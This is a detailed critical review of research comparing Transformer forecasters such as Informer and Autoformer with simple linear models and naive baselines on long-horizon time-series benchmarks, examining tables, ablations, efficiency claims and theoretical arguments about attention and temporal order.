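In the journal version that December, Hewamalage and colleagues did name Informer, and they tested a better-specified statistical model against its published scores. Dynamic harmonic regression represents each cycle by sine and cosine waves and fits an ARIMA model to what remains. They used daily and yearly waves for ETTh1, and added weekly ones for Electricity. These are the univariate MSE scores at the longest horizon of each dataset:

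| Model | ETTh1, 720 steps | Electricity, 960 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Informer | 0.269 | 0.582 |
| Informer with full attention | 0.257 | 0.594 |
| ARIMA without seasonal terms | 0.659 | 1.370 |
| Harmonic regression with ARIMA errors | 0.140 | 0.433 |

The result covers only two series, but at the long horizons Informer was designed for. The ARIMA part of harmonic regression still forecasts one step at a time, while the waves are fixed functions of the date and accumulate no error. This suggests that a good part of ARIMA's weakness in the Informer paper probably came from its lack of cycles, rather than from iteration alone.

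### Three linear models

Zeng and colleagues attributed the earlier baselines' poor results to iterated forecasting. To test whether direct forecasting accounted for the Transformers' reported gains, they built the simplest direct forecaster they could. If one linear layer without attention matched the Transformers, attention would not be needed to explain their scores.

Write x for the L past values of one channel, x_L for the last of them, and x̂ for the T predictions. The three models are:

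- Linear: x̂ = Wx
- DLinear: x̂ = Wₛ(x − m) + Wₜm, where m is the moving average of x over 25 steps
- NLinear: x̂ = W(x − x_L) + x_L, with x_L subtracted from every past value and added back to every prediction

NLinear has as many weights as Linear, and DLinear has twice as many. With an input length of L = 96 and a forecast horizon of T = 720, DLinear has 138,240 weights. Zeng and colleagues list 139,700 parameters for it, which is consistent with two layers that each add a separate constant to each of the 720 predicted steps.

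"Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?" also reports time and memory use on Electricity at these settings. DLinear took 0.4 milliseconds per run. At this window length, Informer (49.3 milliseconds) and Autoformer (164.1) were both slower than an ordinary Transformer with full attention and a one-pass decoder (26.8). Informer used less memory than the ordinary Transformer (about 3,900 MiB against 6,100), but Autoformer used more (about 7,600).

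DLinear takes its trend split from Autoformer, including the 25-step moving average. Because a moving average is itself a weighted sum of past values, Linear could produce any DLinear forecast with a different W. The split does, however, affect which weights training finds. In the first version of their paper, Zeng and colleagues reported that removing the split raised the MSE on ETTm2 at 720 steps from 0.415 to 0.674, while on Traffic it stayed at 0.645.

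NLinear is meant for series whose level changes between training and testing. If the window is 10, 12, 11, 13, subtracting the last value gives −3, −1, −2, 0. A row of W that gives weight ½ to each of the two middle values then produces −1.5, and adding 13 back gives a forecast of 11.5. If every value in the window were 100 higher, the forecast would also be 100 higher, at 111.5. A plain Linear row whose weights sum to 0.9 would raise its forecast by only 90. When all of NLinear's weights are zero, it is identical to Repeat.

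The trained weights of a linear model are easy to inspect. On Electricity, DLinear's prediction for the first future hour depended mainly on the values 24, 48, 72 and 96 hours earlier. Those are the delays Auto-Correlation selects for a clean daily cycle in a four-day window. On exchange rates, the trend layer gave most weight to the latest values, which makes it similar to Repeat.

### The comparison on nine datasets

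Zeng and colleagues compared the models on nine datasets at four horizons each, which gives 36 pairs. They ran the linear models, Repeat and Pyraformer themselves and copied the other Transformer scores from the FEDformer paper. On six of the datasets, the copied scores for Informer and Autoformer originally come from Wu and colleagues. In the final version, the linear models used a look-back window of 336 steps and the Transformers used 96. The table gives the MSE on five datasets, with all four horizons for Exchange-Rate.

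| Dataset | T | Informer | Autoformer | FEDformer | DLinear | NLinear | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 96 | 0.274 | 0.201 | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 1.588 |
| | 720 | 0.373 | 0.254 | 0.246 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 1.647 |
| Weather | 96 | 0.300 | 0.266 | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.259 |
| | 720 | 1.059 | 0.419 | 0.403 | 0.323 | 0.338 | 0.465 |
| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.865 | 0.449 | 0.376 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 1.295 |
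| | 720 | 1.181 | 0.514 | 0.506 | 0.472 | 0.440 | 1.339 |
| ETTh2 | 96 | 3.755 | 0.358 | 0.346 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.432 |
| | 720 | 3.647 | 0.515 | 0.463 | 0.605 | 0.394 | 0.588 |
| Exchange-Rate | 96 | 0.847 | 0.197 | 0.148 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.081 |
| | 192 | 1.204 | 0.300 | 0.271 | 0.157 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| | 336 | 1.672 | 0.509 | 0.460 | 0.305 | 0.331 | 0.305 |
| | 720 | 2.478 | 1.447 | 1.195 | 0.643 | 1.033 | 0.823 |

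Counting the pairs in which each baseline has the lower MSE gives the following tallies out of 36.

| Baseline | Beats Informer | Beats Autoformer | Beats FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Linear | 36 | 34 | 33 |
| DLinear | 36 | 35 | 35 |
| NLinear | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Autoformer beats DLinear only on ETTh2 at 720 steps, where even Repeat has a lower error than DLinear. It also beats plain Linear there and on ETTh1 at the same horizon. The level of both series shifts between the training and test periods, and NLinear, which carries the latest level into its forecast, does best on both.

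NLinear's MSE is on average 29 per cent lower than Autoformer's, and the smallest reduction is 14 per cent. Wu and colleagues published the standard deviation of Autoformer's scores over three runs for 24 of the 36 pairs. In all 24, NLinear's MSE is more than two of those standard deviations below Autoformer's mean score, so luck with random starting weights is unlikely to explain the difference.

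Copying scores made Informer look worse on some data. On ETTh2 at 336 steps, its MSE is 4.721 in this comparison, while Zhou and colleagues had reported 2.723 after searching for a good window length. But NLinear scored 0.357 and Repeat 0.591, so Informer ranks below both with either figure.

The first version of the paper made a more modest case. Its only linear model was DLinear, which had the same 96-step input window as the Transformers (36 on ILI), and Zeng and colleagues wrote that it won "in most cases". By MSE, DLinear beat Informer in all 36 dataset-horizon pairs, Autoformer in 31 and FEDformer in 25. They added Linear and NLinear in August 2022, and the main table of the final version uses the longer window.

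These results show that a model can match or beat such scores without attention. They are weaker evidence for Zeng and colleagues' explanation, because the tables contain no iterated version of the linear layer. Comparing it with the direct version would have shown how much of the linear model's accuracy comes from direct forecasting. The closest evidence is Zhou and colleagues' test of two decoders in Informer, where iteration hurt accuracy at 480 steps but not at 336.

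### Do the linear models win "in all cases"?

In the abstract of the final version, published at AAAI in 2023, Zeng and colleagues write that the linear models outperform the Transformers "in all cases". They support this with a column in the main table that compares the best of the three linear models with the best Transformer for each dataset and horizon. The best linear model is DLinear on Exchange-Rate, NLinear on ILI, and plain Linear on Weather at 192 steps. Someone making a real forecast would have to choose among the three before seeing the test data.

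NLinear alone has a lower MSE and a lower MAE than Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer for every pair of dataset and horizon. Its average improvement over the best Transformer is 22 per cent, only slightly less than the 24 per cent from choosing the best of the three linear models for each pair. The largest loss from using NLinear throughout is on Exchange-Rate at 720 steps, where the improvement drops from 46 to 14 per cent.

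*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* also describes the margin as often between 20 and 50 per cent. It is at least 20 per cent in 21 of the 36 pairs. On ETTh1 it ranges from 0.8 per cent at 96 steps, effectively a tie with FEDformer, to 13 per cent at 720.

The comparison with FEDformer overstated NLinear's advantage on four datasets. FEDformer has two versions, one based on Fourier transforms and one on wavelets, and Zeng and colleagues used the Fourier version as the more accurate. But an appendix table in the first version of their paper gives the wavelet version a lower MSE at every horizon on Electricity, Exchange-Rate, Traffic and ILI. At the shortest ILI horizon, the wavelet version's MSE is 2.203, compared with 3.228 for the Fourier version, which reduces NLinear's improvement from 48 to 24 per cent. NLinear still beats the better of the two versions in all 36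 pairs of dataset and horizon.

The phrase "in all cases" is inaccurate for the univariate experiments, which cover the four ETT datasets. In 3 of the 16 pairs of dataset and horizon, a Transformer has a lower MSE than all three linear models. FEDformer wins on ETTh2 at 96 steps (0.128 against 0.129), and LogTrans wins at 720 steps on ETTh2 (0.218 against 0.225) and ETTm2 (0.160 against 0.170). NLinear beats both Informer and Autoformer in all 16 pairs, so the phrase is accurate for those two models if it refers to NLinear, but not if it refers to DLinear, the variant that later papers cite most often.

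The main table contains a further exception, which is almost certainly a misprint. It lists Pyraformer's MSE on ILI at 24 steps as 1.420, below NLinear's 1.683. The matching MAE is 2.012, and the two can't both be right, because an MSE can't be smaller than the square of the MAE, here 4.05. The first version has 7.394 for the same entry. Compared with that version, Pyraformer's MSE values on the five datasets outside ETT have moved down one row, so the first value appears twice and the last is missing. The 1.420 belongs to Weather at 720 steps. The improvement column was evidently calculated before this shift, since its figure for the ILI row, 47.86 per cent, is based on FEDformer as the best Transformer.

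LogTrans's scores on ETTh2 at 336 steps, an MSE of 1.124 and an MAE of 1.604, are impossible by the same inequality. Autoformer's MSE on ETTm2 at 720 steps is 0.433 in the table, but Wu and colleagues reported 0.422. None of these errors affects the tallies above.

### Where repeating the last value wins

Repeat beats Informer at all four horizons on four datasets (Exchange-Rate, Weather, ETTh2 and ETTm2), and Informer wins at every horizon on the other five. Four datasets out of nine is a fairer summary than 16 dataset-horizon pairs out of 36, because the horizons of one dataset share most of their test data.

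On ETTh2, Informer's MSE is between 3.6 and 5.6, several times the MSE of a forecast at about the right level. Repeat gets the level roughly right by copying the last observed value, while Informer has no direct path from input to output. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two.

Repeat beats Autoformer on Exchange-Rate at all four horizons and on Weather at 96 steps. The Weather result is nearly a tie, at 0.259 for Repeat and 0.266 for Autoformer, whose standard deviation over three runs was 0.007. Autoformer is better in the other 31 pairs, by a wide margin on Electricity and Traffic. Repeat ignores the daily cycle in those two datasets, so it is a very weak baseline there. A seasonal naive forecast would have been the natural baseline for them, but Zeng and colleagues did not include one.

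The choice of error measure matters more for Repeat than for the linear models. By MAE, Repeat beats Informer in 21 pairs and Autoformer in 9, including all four horizons on Weather. At the three longer Weather horizons, it has a lower MAE than Autoformer and a higher MSE, so its typical error is smaller but it makes more large errors. The first version of the paper claimed that Repeat beat all the Transformers on Weather by more than 10 per cent, a claim the final version omits. The claim holds for MAE at three of the four horizons, but FEDformer has a lower MSE at all four.

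### Why the last value is hard to beat on exchange rates

On Exchange-Rate, Repeat has a lower MSE than every Transformer in the comparison, and it also beats the displaced Pyraformer scores at every horizon. Zeng and colleagues put the margin at around 45 per cent, which is the figure against FEDformer at 96 steps. At 720 steps, it shrinks to 31 per cent.

Hewamalage and colleagues independently obtained nearly the same result. Their naive forecast had an MSE of 0.078, 0.158, 0.287 and 0.817 at the four horizons. They reran Autoformer and got 0.149, 0.299, 0.460 and 1.552, so its higher error doesn't depend on copied numbers. They concluded that Autoformer was "essentially useless on this particular dataset".

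The explanation is that exchange rates come close to a random walk, for which the last value is the best possible forecast by expected squared error. A survey by Rossi, cited by Hewamalage and colleagues, found that a random walk without drift was the hardest benchmark to beat, even for forecasters with additional economic information. Economists have reason to expect this, because traders would act on any profitable forecast from past prices, moving the price until the opportunity was gone.

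A model that looks for a trend in such data does worse than one that does not. Suppose each step of the walk has variance σ². Repeat's expected squared error h steps ahead is hσ². A simple trend forecast draws a line from the first to the last value of the window and extends it. The slope of that line is pure noise, with variance σ²/(L − 1), and the forecast multiplies it by h. Its expected squared error is therefore

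hσ² + h²σ²/(L − 1) = hσ² [1 + h/(L − 1)].

With L = 96, the trend forecast's expected squared error is twice Repeat's at 96 steps ahead and 8.6 times Repeat's at 720. The trend in the window carries no information about the future, though it may look convincing on a plot.

Hewamalage and colleagues illustrated the danger by forecasting a simulated random walk 60 steps ahead. The naive forecast had an RMSE of 3.04, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) 3.18, ARIMA 6.44, a support vector machine 17.88 and a neural network 35.22. One forecast of one series can't rank these methods, but it shows how large a flexible model's error can be when there is no pattern to learn.

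Zeng and colleagues similarly suggest that the Transformers overfit to sudden changes in the training data and then predict the wrong trends, and they show an example. A rough calculation supports the view that Autoformer learned something harmful. Its decoder starts from the mean of the second half of the window, which is 48 values when L = 96. On an exact random walk, forecasting that mean at every step would add 15.5σ² to the expected squared error. Repeat's error averages 48.5σ² over a 96-step horizon and 360.5σ² over 720 steps, so the starting point alone would raise the MSE by about 32 per cent at 96 steps and 4 per cent at 720. Autoformer's published MSE was 143 per cent above Repeat's at 96 steps and 76 per cent above it at 720. If the random walk is a good approximation, most of the excess came from what the network added to its starting point.

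Repeat also beats the linear model NLinear, with a lower MSE and MAE at all four horizons. NLinear would equal Repeat if all its weights were zero, so the corrections it learned from the training data made its test forecasts worse. DLinear ties with Repeat on MSE at 96 and 336 steps and beats it at 192 and 720, but Repeat has the lower MAE at every horizon except 720.

DLinear's large lead at 720 steps, 0.643 to 0.823, suggests that the series had some trend to exploit. But the test set has room for only two non-overlapping forecasts of that length, so one long movement in a few currencies could produce the whole difference.

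The 2022 paper that introduced FiLM, a neural forecaster, reported an MSE of 0.727 on Exchange-Rate at 720 steps, which would beat the naive forecast's 0.817. Hewamalage and colleagues ran the published code in five trials, each averaged over five random seeds, and got scores between 1.100 and 1.491. They concluded that the reported win was most likely due to chance. They also listed eight other papers that introduced neural forecasters and tested them on the same exchange rates without a naive benchmark.

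## 2022: experiments on what the Transformers take from their input

Zeng and colleagues blamed the Transformers' weak results on attention. They argued that attention loses the order of the time steps, and that this order carries most of the information in a time series. To test this, they varied the models' inputs, components and training data and measured how the error changed. They ran the Transformers with the default settings of the published code.

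### Shuffling the input window

The shuffling test randomly reordered the values in each input window before the model added its positional and calendar information, so most values were labeled with the wrong time step. A second version swapped the two halves of the window. The table gives the MSE averaged over five runs, and the average change over all four horizons.

| Dataset | Model | In order, T = 96 | Shuffled, T = 96 | In order, T = 720 | Shuffled, T = 720 | Change, shuffled | Change, halves swapped |
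|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Linear | 0.395 | 0.824 | 0.520 | 0.846 | +81% | +5% |
| | FEDformer | 0.376 | 0.753 | 0.468 | 0.720 | +73% | +3% |
| | Autoformer | 0.455 | 0.838 | 0.525 | 0.696 | +57% | +0.5% |
| | Informer | 0.974 | 0.971 | 2.720 | 2.716 | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| Exchange-Rate | Linear | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.806 | 0.819 | +27% | +47% |
| | FEDformer | 0.161 | 0.160 | 1.122 | 1.122 | −0.1% | +0.2% |
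| | Autoformer | 0.152 | 0.158 | 1.113 | 1.113 | +0.1% | +1% |
| | Informer | 0.952 | 1.004 | 1.198 | 1.210 | +2% | +0.2% |

The published averages for Informer are a rise of 2 per cent on ETTh1 and a fall of 0.1 per cent on Exchange-Rate. The individual scores give the reverse, as in the table, so the two averages were probably swapped. Shuffling hardly affected Informer in either case.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the Transformers don't preserve temporal order well, but the ETTh1 results support this only for Informer. Shuffling the input hurt FEDformer almost as much as it hurt Linear, and it raised Autoformer's error by more than half. Zeng and colleagues attribute these two models' sensitivity to their built-in assumptions about periodicity.

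Another possible explanation for Informer's result is that the model had little accuracy to lose. On ETTh1, its MSE with correctly ordered windows (0.974 to 2.720) was higher than Linear's with shuffled ones (0.824 to 0.846). Shuffling also wouldn't affect a forecaster that always predicts the training mean or one that uses only calendar information. The test can't distinguish a design that can't use order from a model that learned little from its window in these runs. Informer also performed unusually poorly at long horizons in this test. At 720 steps, its MSE was 2.720, compared with 1.181 in the main comparison.

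The most useful information in the order of Exchange-Rate values is which one came last. At all four horizons, Linear had a lower error with shuffled windows than any of the three Transformers had with ordered ones. The Transformers evidently made little use of the last value, which is consistent with Repeat having beaten them. This doesn't show that they would ignore order in data with more structure, and two of them did use it on ETTh1.

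Swapping the halves of the input raised Linear's error on Exchange-Rate from 0.080 to 0.169, close to the increase a random walk would produce. On a random walk, Repeat's expected squared error, averaged over 96 steps, is 48.5σ², where σ² is the variance of one step. Swapping the halves of a 96-step window puts a value from 48 steps earlier in last place, which adds 48σ² and roughly doubles the error. The match suggests that the window had 96 steps. The swap was probably done only at test time, since a linear layer trained on swapped windows could learn the new positions without losing accuracy.

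The same swap of input halves is a weak test on ETTh1. Each half of a 96-hour window is exactly two days long, so every reading moves to a position with the same hour of the day and the daily cycle stays intact.

Some evidence suggests that Informer can be sensitive to the order of its input in classification, a different task from forecasting. In *Large Language Models Surpass Domain-Specific Architectures for Cardiotocography*, Wong, Shankar and colleagues (2025) trained it to classify 20-minute recordings of fetal heart rate and contractions by the outcome of the pregnancy. They then cut the recordings into ten-second pieces, shuffled them and masked some segments. The AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, fell by 15 to 18 per cent for Informer and two other general time-series models, though the masking may have caused part of the loss.

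### From Informer to a linear layer in three steps

Zeng and colleagues also simplified Informer in three stages. They first replaced each attention layer with a linear layer, whose weights do not depend on the input. Next they removed the other components, such as the feed-forward layers, which left a linear layer and the embedding layers that turn readings and calendar information into vectors. Finally they removed the embedding layers. The window had 96 steps in every test, and the scores are MSE.

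| Dataset | Model | T = 96 | T = 192 | T = 336 | T = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange-Rate | Informer | 0.847 | 1.204 | 1.672 | 2.478 |
| | Attention replaced | 1.003 | 0.979 | 1.498 | 2.102 |
| | Embedding and linear layer | 0.173 | 0.443 | 1.288 | 2.026 |
| | Linear layer only | 0.084 | 0.155 | 0.301 | 0.763 |
| ETTh1 | Informer | 0.865 | 1.008 | 1.107 | 1.181 |
| | Attention replaced | 0.613 | 0.759 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
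| | Embedding and linear layer | 0.454 | 0.686 | 0.821 | 1.051 |
| | Linear layer only | 0.400 | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.515 |

The error fell after 22 of the 24 changes. It rose on Exchange-Rate at 96 steps when the linear layer replaced attention, and on ETTh1 at 720 steps when the feed-forward layers and other components were removed. In the preprint, Zeng and colleagues concluded that attention was unnecessary, at least on these benchmarks. In the AAAI version, they wrote only that the result challenged the need for these components.

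Replacing attention is the only change that tests it directly. On ETTh1, this lowered the error by 17 to 29 per cent, which is fairly strong evidence against Informer's version of attention there. On Exchange-Rate, it accounted for only 13 and 22 per cent of the total fall in error at 336 and 720 steps, while almost three quarters came from removing the embedding layers. Those layers mix the channels, which Linear keeps separate. Channel mixing may therefore have increased the error on Exchange-Rate more than attention did, though removing the embedding layers also removed the calendar information.

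Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025) ran a cleaner version of the experiment in *Why Attention Fails* on two later models: PatchTST, which applies attention to short segments of a series, and iTransformer, which applies it to whole channels. They replaced only the matrix of attention weights, using zeros, equal weights, or a learned matrix that stays the same for every window. On most datasets the error barely changed. On Weather at 96 steps, PatchTST had an MSE of 0.157 with attention and 0.154 with equal weights. Zeros slightly increased the error on Electricity and Traffic, but equal weights did not, so some mixing of information helped there even when the weights did not depend on the content.

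### Longer and more distant windows

A model that can find patterns in past data should benefit from a longer input. Zeng and colleagues tested twelve input lengths from 24 to 720 steps on Traffic and Electricity, with a horizon of 720. In an appendix, they repeated the test on other datasets at a short and a long horizon. As the input grew, the Transformers' errors stayed level or rose, while the linear models' errors fell substantially. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the Transformers were fitting noise. Part of the linear models' gain comes from inputs long enough to cover a full week, which takes at least 168 steps of hourly data.

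An independent test showed a similar but less regular pattern. In the survey *Transformers in Time Series*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) forecast 96 steps of ETTm2 from input windows of 96 to 1,440 steps. Autoformer's MSE rose from 0.239 with the shortest window to 0.552 with the longest. Informer's fell from 0.428 to 0.385 when the window doubled to 192 steps, then rose to 1.898 at 1,440.

Zeng and colleagues cite the Informer paper as showing the same pattern, but in most of its results longer windows lowered the error. In univariate forecasts of ETTh1 720 hours ahead, Zhou and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.271 with a 720-hour window and 0.257 with a 2,880-hour one. For 48-hour forecasts, longer windows raised the error at first and then lowered it. These tests used one channel, which may explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues also kept the default settings at every length, so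 they measured the effect of changing only the window, not the best each model could do with a long one. Some later Transformers gain from longer windows.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the most recent data matter by forecasting the same 720 steps from either the 96 steps just before them or the 96 steps before those.

| Dataset | Model | Near window | Far window | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
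| Electricity | FEDformer | 0.251 | 0.265 | +6% |
| | Autoformer | 0.255 | 0.287 | +13% |
| Traffic | FEDformer | 0.631 | 0.645 | +2% |
| | Autoformer | 0.677 | 0.675 | −0.3% |

Zeng and colleagues infer that the models pick up only the general trend and periodicity, which a model with far fewer parameters could capture. Zhou and colleagues had reported almost the same result, that Informer lost little accuracy when a gap preceded the forecast, but they interpreted it as a strength.

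The numbers alone do not establish either interpretation. Electricity and Traffic are hourly and strongly periodic, and the far window lies exactly four days earlier, so it shows the daily cycle at the same phase. Any competent forecaster might therefore lose little accuracy by using it. A linear model in the same test would have shown whether the Transformers lost less than they should have, but Zeng and colleagues did not include one.

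### Position and calendar information

The next experiment removed the positional embeddings, the timestamp embeddings (which carry the calendar information) or both. It used the Traffic dataset with a 96-step window, and the scores are again MSE.

| Model | Embeddings | 96 | 192 | 336 | 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | Both | 0.719 | 0.696 | 0.777 | 0.864 |
| | No position | 1.035 | 1.186 | 1.307 | 1.472 |
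| | No timestamps | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.903 | 1.259 |
| | Neither | 1.038 | 1.351 | 1.491 | 1.512 |
| Autoformer | Both | 0.629 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.638 |
| | No position | 0.613 | 0.616 | 0.622 | 0.660 |
| | No timestamps | 0.681 | 0.665 | 0.908 | 0.769 |
| | Neither | 0.672 | 0.811 | 1.133 | 1.300 |

Without positional embeddings, Informer's error rose by 44 to 70 per cent, which is strong evidence that the model uses position. The result also supports the view that shuffling the input barely raised Informer's error on ETTh1 only because its forecasts there were already poor.

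Still, the increase doesn't prove that Informer uses the order of past values. The placeholders in its decoder differ only in their position and timestamp embeddings. Without positions, only the timestamps distinguish them, and without either embedding they are nearly interchangeable, so the model can hardly predict different values for different hours. Removing positions from the encoder alone would have separated this effect from the effect of losing the order of past values.

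Autoformer did slightly better without positional embeddings at three of the four horizons. Its scores without them are identical to its standard Traffic scores in the main comparison, so the standard Autoformer apparently has none. It depends much more on timestamps. Removing them from the standard version raised its error by 10 per cent at 96 steps and 97 per cent at 720. The same change raised FEDformer's error by only 6 per cent at 720 steps.

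### Less training data

Transformers in other fields learn from very large datasets, so their weakness in forecasting might come from too little training data. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training on one year of Traffic (8,760 hours) instead of the usual 70 per cent of the series (about 12,280 hours). With the shorter training set, FEDformer's MSE fell by about 3 per cent at every horizon, for example from 0.587 to 0.568 at 96 steps. Autoformer's MSE fell at three horizons and rose from 0.616 to 0.621 at 192 steps. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a whole year may contain clearer patterns than a longer but incomplete period, and conclude that the amount of training data does not limit these models.

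That conclusion is too strong. The experiment removed 29 per cent of the data from one dataset, the largest of the nine. Losing those months did no harm, perhaps because they resembled the test period less than the rest did. But the objection is about what would happen with ten or a hundred times as much data, which shortening a series cannot show. The experiment also left out Informer and the eight smaller datasets, where a shortage of data would be more likely.

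Wen and colleagues found that adding layers did not improve forecasts on ETTm2. Informer's MSE was 0.428 with 3 layers and 1.623 with 48. They write that an ordinary Transformer needs a lot of data to avoid overfitting. A shortage of data could explain this result, but so could a design unsuited to the task.

### Measured cost

Informer and Autoformer were presented as efficient as well as accurate. Zeng and colleagues measured the computing resources the models actually used on Electricity with a 96-step input window and a 720-step horizon, and gave the plain Transformer the same one-pass decoder as the others. The second column shows how resource use was claimed to grow with sequence length L.

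| Model | Growth | Multiply-add operations | Parameters | Time per run | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | L | 0.04 billion | 0.14 million | 0.4 ms | 687 MiB |
| Transformer | L² | 4.03 billion | 13.61 million | 26.8 ms | 6,091 MiB |
| Informer | L log L | 3.93 billion | 14.39 million | 49.3 ms | 3,869 MiB |
| Autoformer | L log L | 4.41 billion | 14.91 million | 164.1 ms | 7,607 MiB |

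At this length, only Informer saved memory and neither model saved time. These results show that the savings were of little use at the lengths in these benchmarks. They don't refute the claimed growth rates, which describe how time and memory use increase with L, not how much a model uses at a given length.

This is because, by a rough count, the part of attention that grows quadratically with sequence length is the smaller part of the computation at these lengths. With vectors of 512 numbers, an attention layer's four learned maps take 4 × 512², or about 1.05 million, multiplications per time step at any sequence length. Comparing one step with all L steps and averaging their values takes 2 × 512 × L, or about 98,000 at L = 96. This second part, the quadratic one, overtakes the first at L = 1,024. A decoder with 48 known steps and 720 placeholders has only 768 steps.

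Part of Informer's claimed speed advantage came from its decoder. Zhou and colleagues counted L decoding steps for the plain Transformer and one for Informer when they compared the models' efficiency. That difference disappears when both models use a one-pass decoder.

### Does attention lose the order of time?

The theoretical argument of Zeng and colleagues has three premises:

1. Self-attention takes no account of the order of its inputs.
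2. Single values in a time series mean little by themselves, so the order matters most.
3. Positional encodings preserve only some of the order.

They conclude that some loss of temporal information is "inevitable".

The statement about self-attention needs qualifying. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, prove that a Transformer block without positional encodings is permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. Each output still corresponds to its own time step, so a later layer can use the order. If the model also has a decoder, the forecast itself does not depend on the input order. An appendix to *Knowledge Amalgamation for Object Detection with Transformers* (2022) proves that reordering what the encoder passes to a standard decoder leaves the decoder's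 output unchanged.

Neither Informer nor Autoformer fits this description exactly. Informer's distilling layers combine neighbouring positions, so they depend on order even without positional encodings. Autoformer compares a series with delayed copies of itself, so shuffling the series changes those comparisons.

Other designs get information about order from other parts of the model. PatchTST ends with a linear layer that has separate weights for each position. When Liang and colleagues set the positional encodings of a trained PatchTST to zero, its MSE stayed at 0.142. The same change reduced the accuracy of ViT, an image classifier of similar design, from 89.8 to 32.4 per cent. *In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2024) reports that TimesFM, a large pretrained forecaster, was as accurate without positional encodings as with them, possibly because each step in that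 model can attend only to earlier steps, which gives a clue to its position.

Linear's accuracy drops when its input is shuffled, which shows that order matters in time series. A model can still receive values out of sequence, as long as it knows when each one occurred. *You May Not Need Order in Time Series Forecasting* (2019) treated attention's indifference to sequence as an advantage and proposed training on past steps sampled out of order. Zeng and colleagues' shuffling was more destructive because it attached the wrong positions to the values.

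The argument therefore rests on the claim that encodings preserve only part of the order. For example, an encoding might add 10 to the first value and 20 to the second, so that 3, 5 becomes 13, 25 and 5, 3 becomes 15, 23. A function that ignores order can then give different results for the two sequences, as the sum of squares does (794 and 754), but a plain average is 19 for both. Informer's sparse attention gives most time steps a plain average of this kind, although each step also keeps its own input.

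Yun and colleagues prove that Transformers with trainable positional encodings can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. Limits on what the architecture can represent therefore do not make the loss of temporal information inevitable. Wen and colleagues cite this theorem when they say that questioning Transformers' potential on the evidence of a few variants is an "overclaim".

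The theorem does not show that training on a few thousand hours of data will find such a function. One step of the proof uses δ⁻ᵈ + 1 attention layers, where δ is the spacing of a grid over the possible inputs and d is the number of values per time step. With δ = 0.1 and d = 7, that is about ten million layers, whereas Informer and Autoformer have a few.

Experiments on whether Transformers learn from the order of their input have had mixed results. *Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for Sequence Modeling* (2023) tests a Transformer on artificial sequences of 32 random values. The model learned a relationship that did not depend on order but had difficulty with one that did. *tsGT* (2024) presents a Transformer forecaster that beat DLinear on ordered input and whose root mean squared error rose by a factor of 3.5 to 12 when its input was shuffled. This shows that a Transformer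 can depend heavily on order, although it is not a long-horizon result, since the Electricity forecasts covered only 24 steps.

A model's sensitivity to shuffling doesn't show which part of the model uses the order of its input. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) applied the shuffling test to forecasters built around large language models, which are themselves Transformers. Shuffling hurt these forecasters about as much after they were modified to test what the language model contributed.

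## 2023 to 2025: whether the comparison was fair

In 2022, Zeng and colleagues gave their linear models 336 past steps and the Transformers only 96. They also compared single-layer models with networks of about 14 million parameters, and defenders of the Transformers objected to this difference in size. Many later papers equalized the input by giving every model 96 steps, which is too short for linear models on several of the datasets.

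### The Hugging Face defence

In June 2023, Eli Simhayev, Kashif Rasul and Niels Rogge defended the Transformers in Hugging Face's *Yes, Transformers are Effective for Time Series Forecasting*. They objected that the 2022 comparison matched a small linear model against very large Transformers, and a model that forecasts each series separately against models that forecast all channels together.

For their own test they made the Transformers small, with internal vectors of 16 numbers instead of Informer's 512. Each model forecast one series at a time, with the same weights for all series. These are the MASE scores:

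| Dataset | Autoformer | DLinear | Autoformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.910 | 0.965 | 6% |
| Electricity | 0.751 | 0.831 | 10% |
| Exchange-Rate | 1.087 | 1.690 | 36% |

Hugging Face describes the set-up only for Traffic, and that test was not long-horizon. The models forecast 24 hours from the previous 48, while the shortest horizon in the usual comparison is 96 hours. DLinear's parameter count confirms these lengths. This version predicts a probability distribution and outputs two numbers for each of the 24 future hours, so each of its two layers has 48 × 48 weights and 48 constants. The total is 4,704 parameters, which rounds to the 4,700 in the published training log.

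For hourly data, MASE divides a model's error by the error of copying the previous day. On Traffic, Autoformer's error was therefore about 9 per cent lower than the error from copying the previous day on the earlier part of each series, and DLinear's was 3.5 per cent lower. The test has no forecast that copies the same day of the previous week, the natural baseline for road traffic. It also has no Repeat forecast for Exchange-Rate, where Repeat had clearly beaten Autoformer in 2022. Saqur and colleagues observed that in 2025 papers testing Transformers on these datasets still left out suitable naive and classical baselines.

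The models also received different inputs. DLinear received only the past 48 values, while the Transformers also received calendar information and, in the published code, selected values from before the 48-hour window. Hugging Face itself attributes DLinear's higher error on Traffic to the missing calendar information, because two days of readings are often not enough to determine whether the next day is a weekday.

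For example, suppose the 8 a.m. reading is 1 on weekdays and 0.4 at weekends. Wednesday, Thursday, Friday and Saturday all follow two weekdays, so the window looks the same before each of them. Any model without calendar inputs, linear or not, must make the same forecast for all four days. The forecast with the lowest average absolute error is 1, which is right for the three weekdays and 0.6 too high for Saturday. With a 168-hour window, a linear layer could copy the value from a week earlier and make no error. Simhayev, Rasul and Rogge acknowledge that a long enough window would solve the weekend problem, but point out that monthly or quarterly patterns would need a much longer one.

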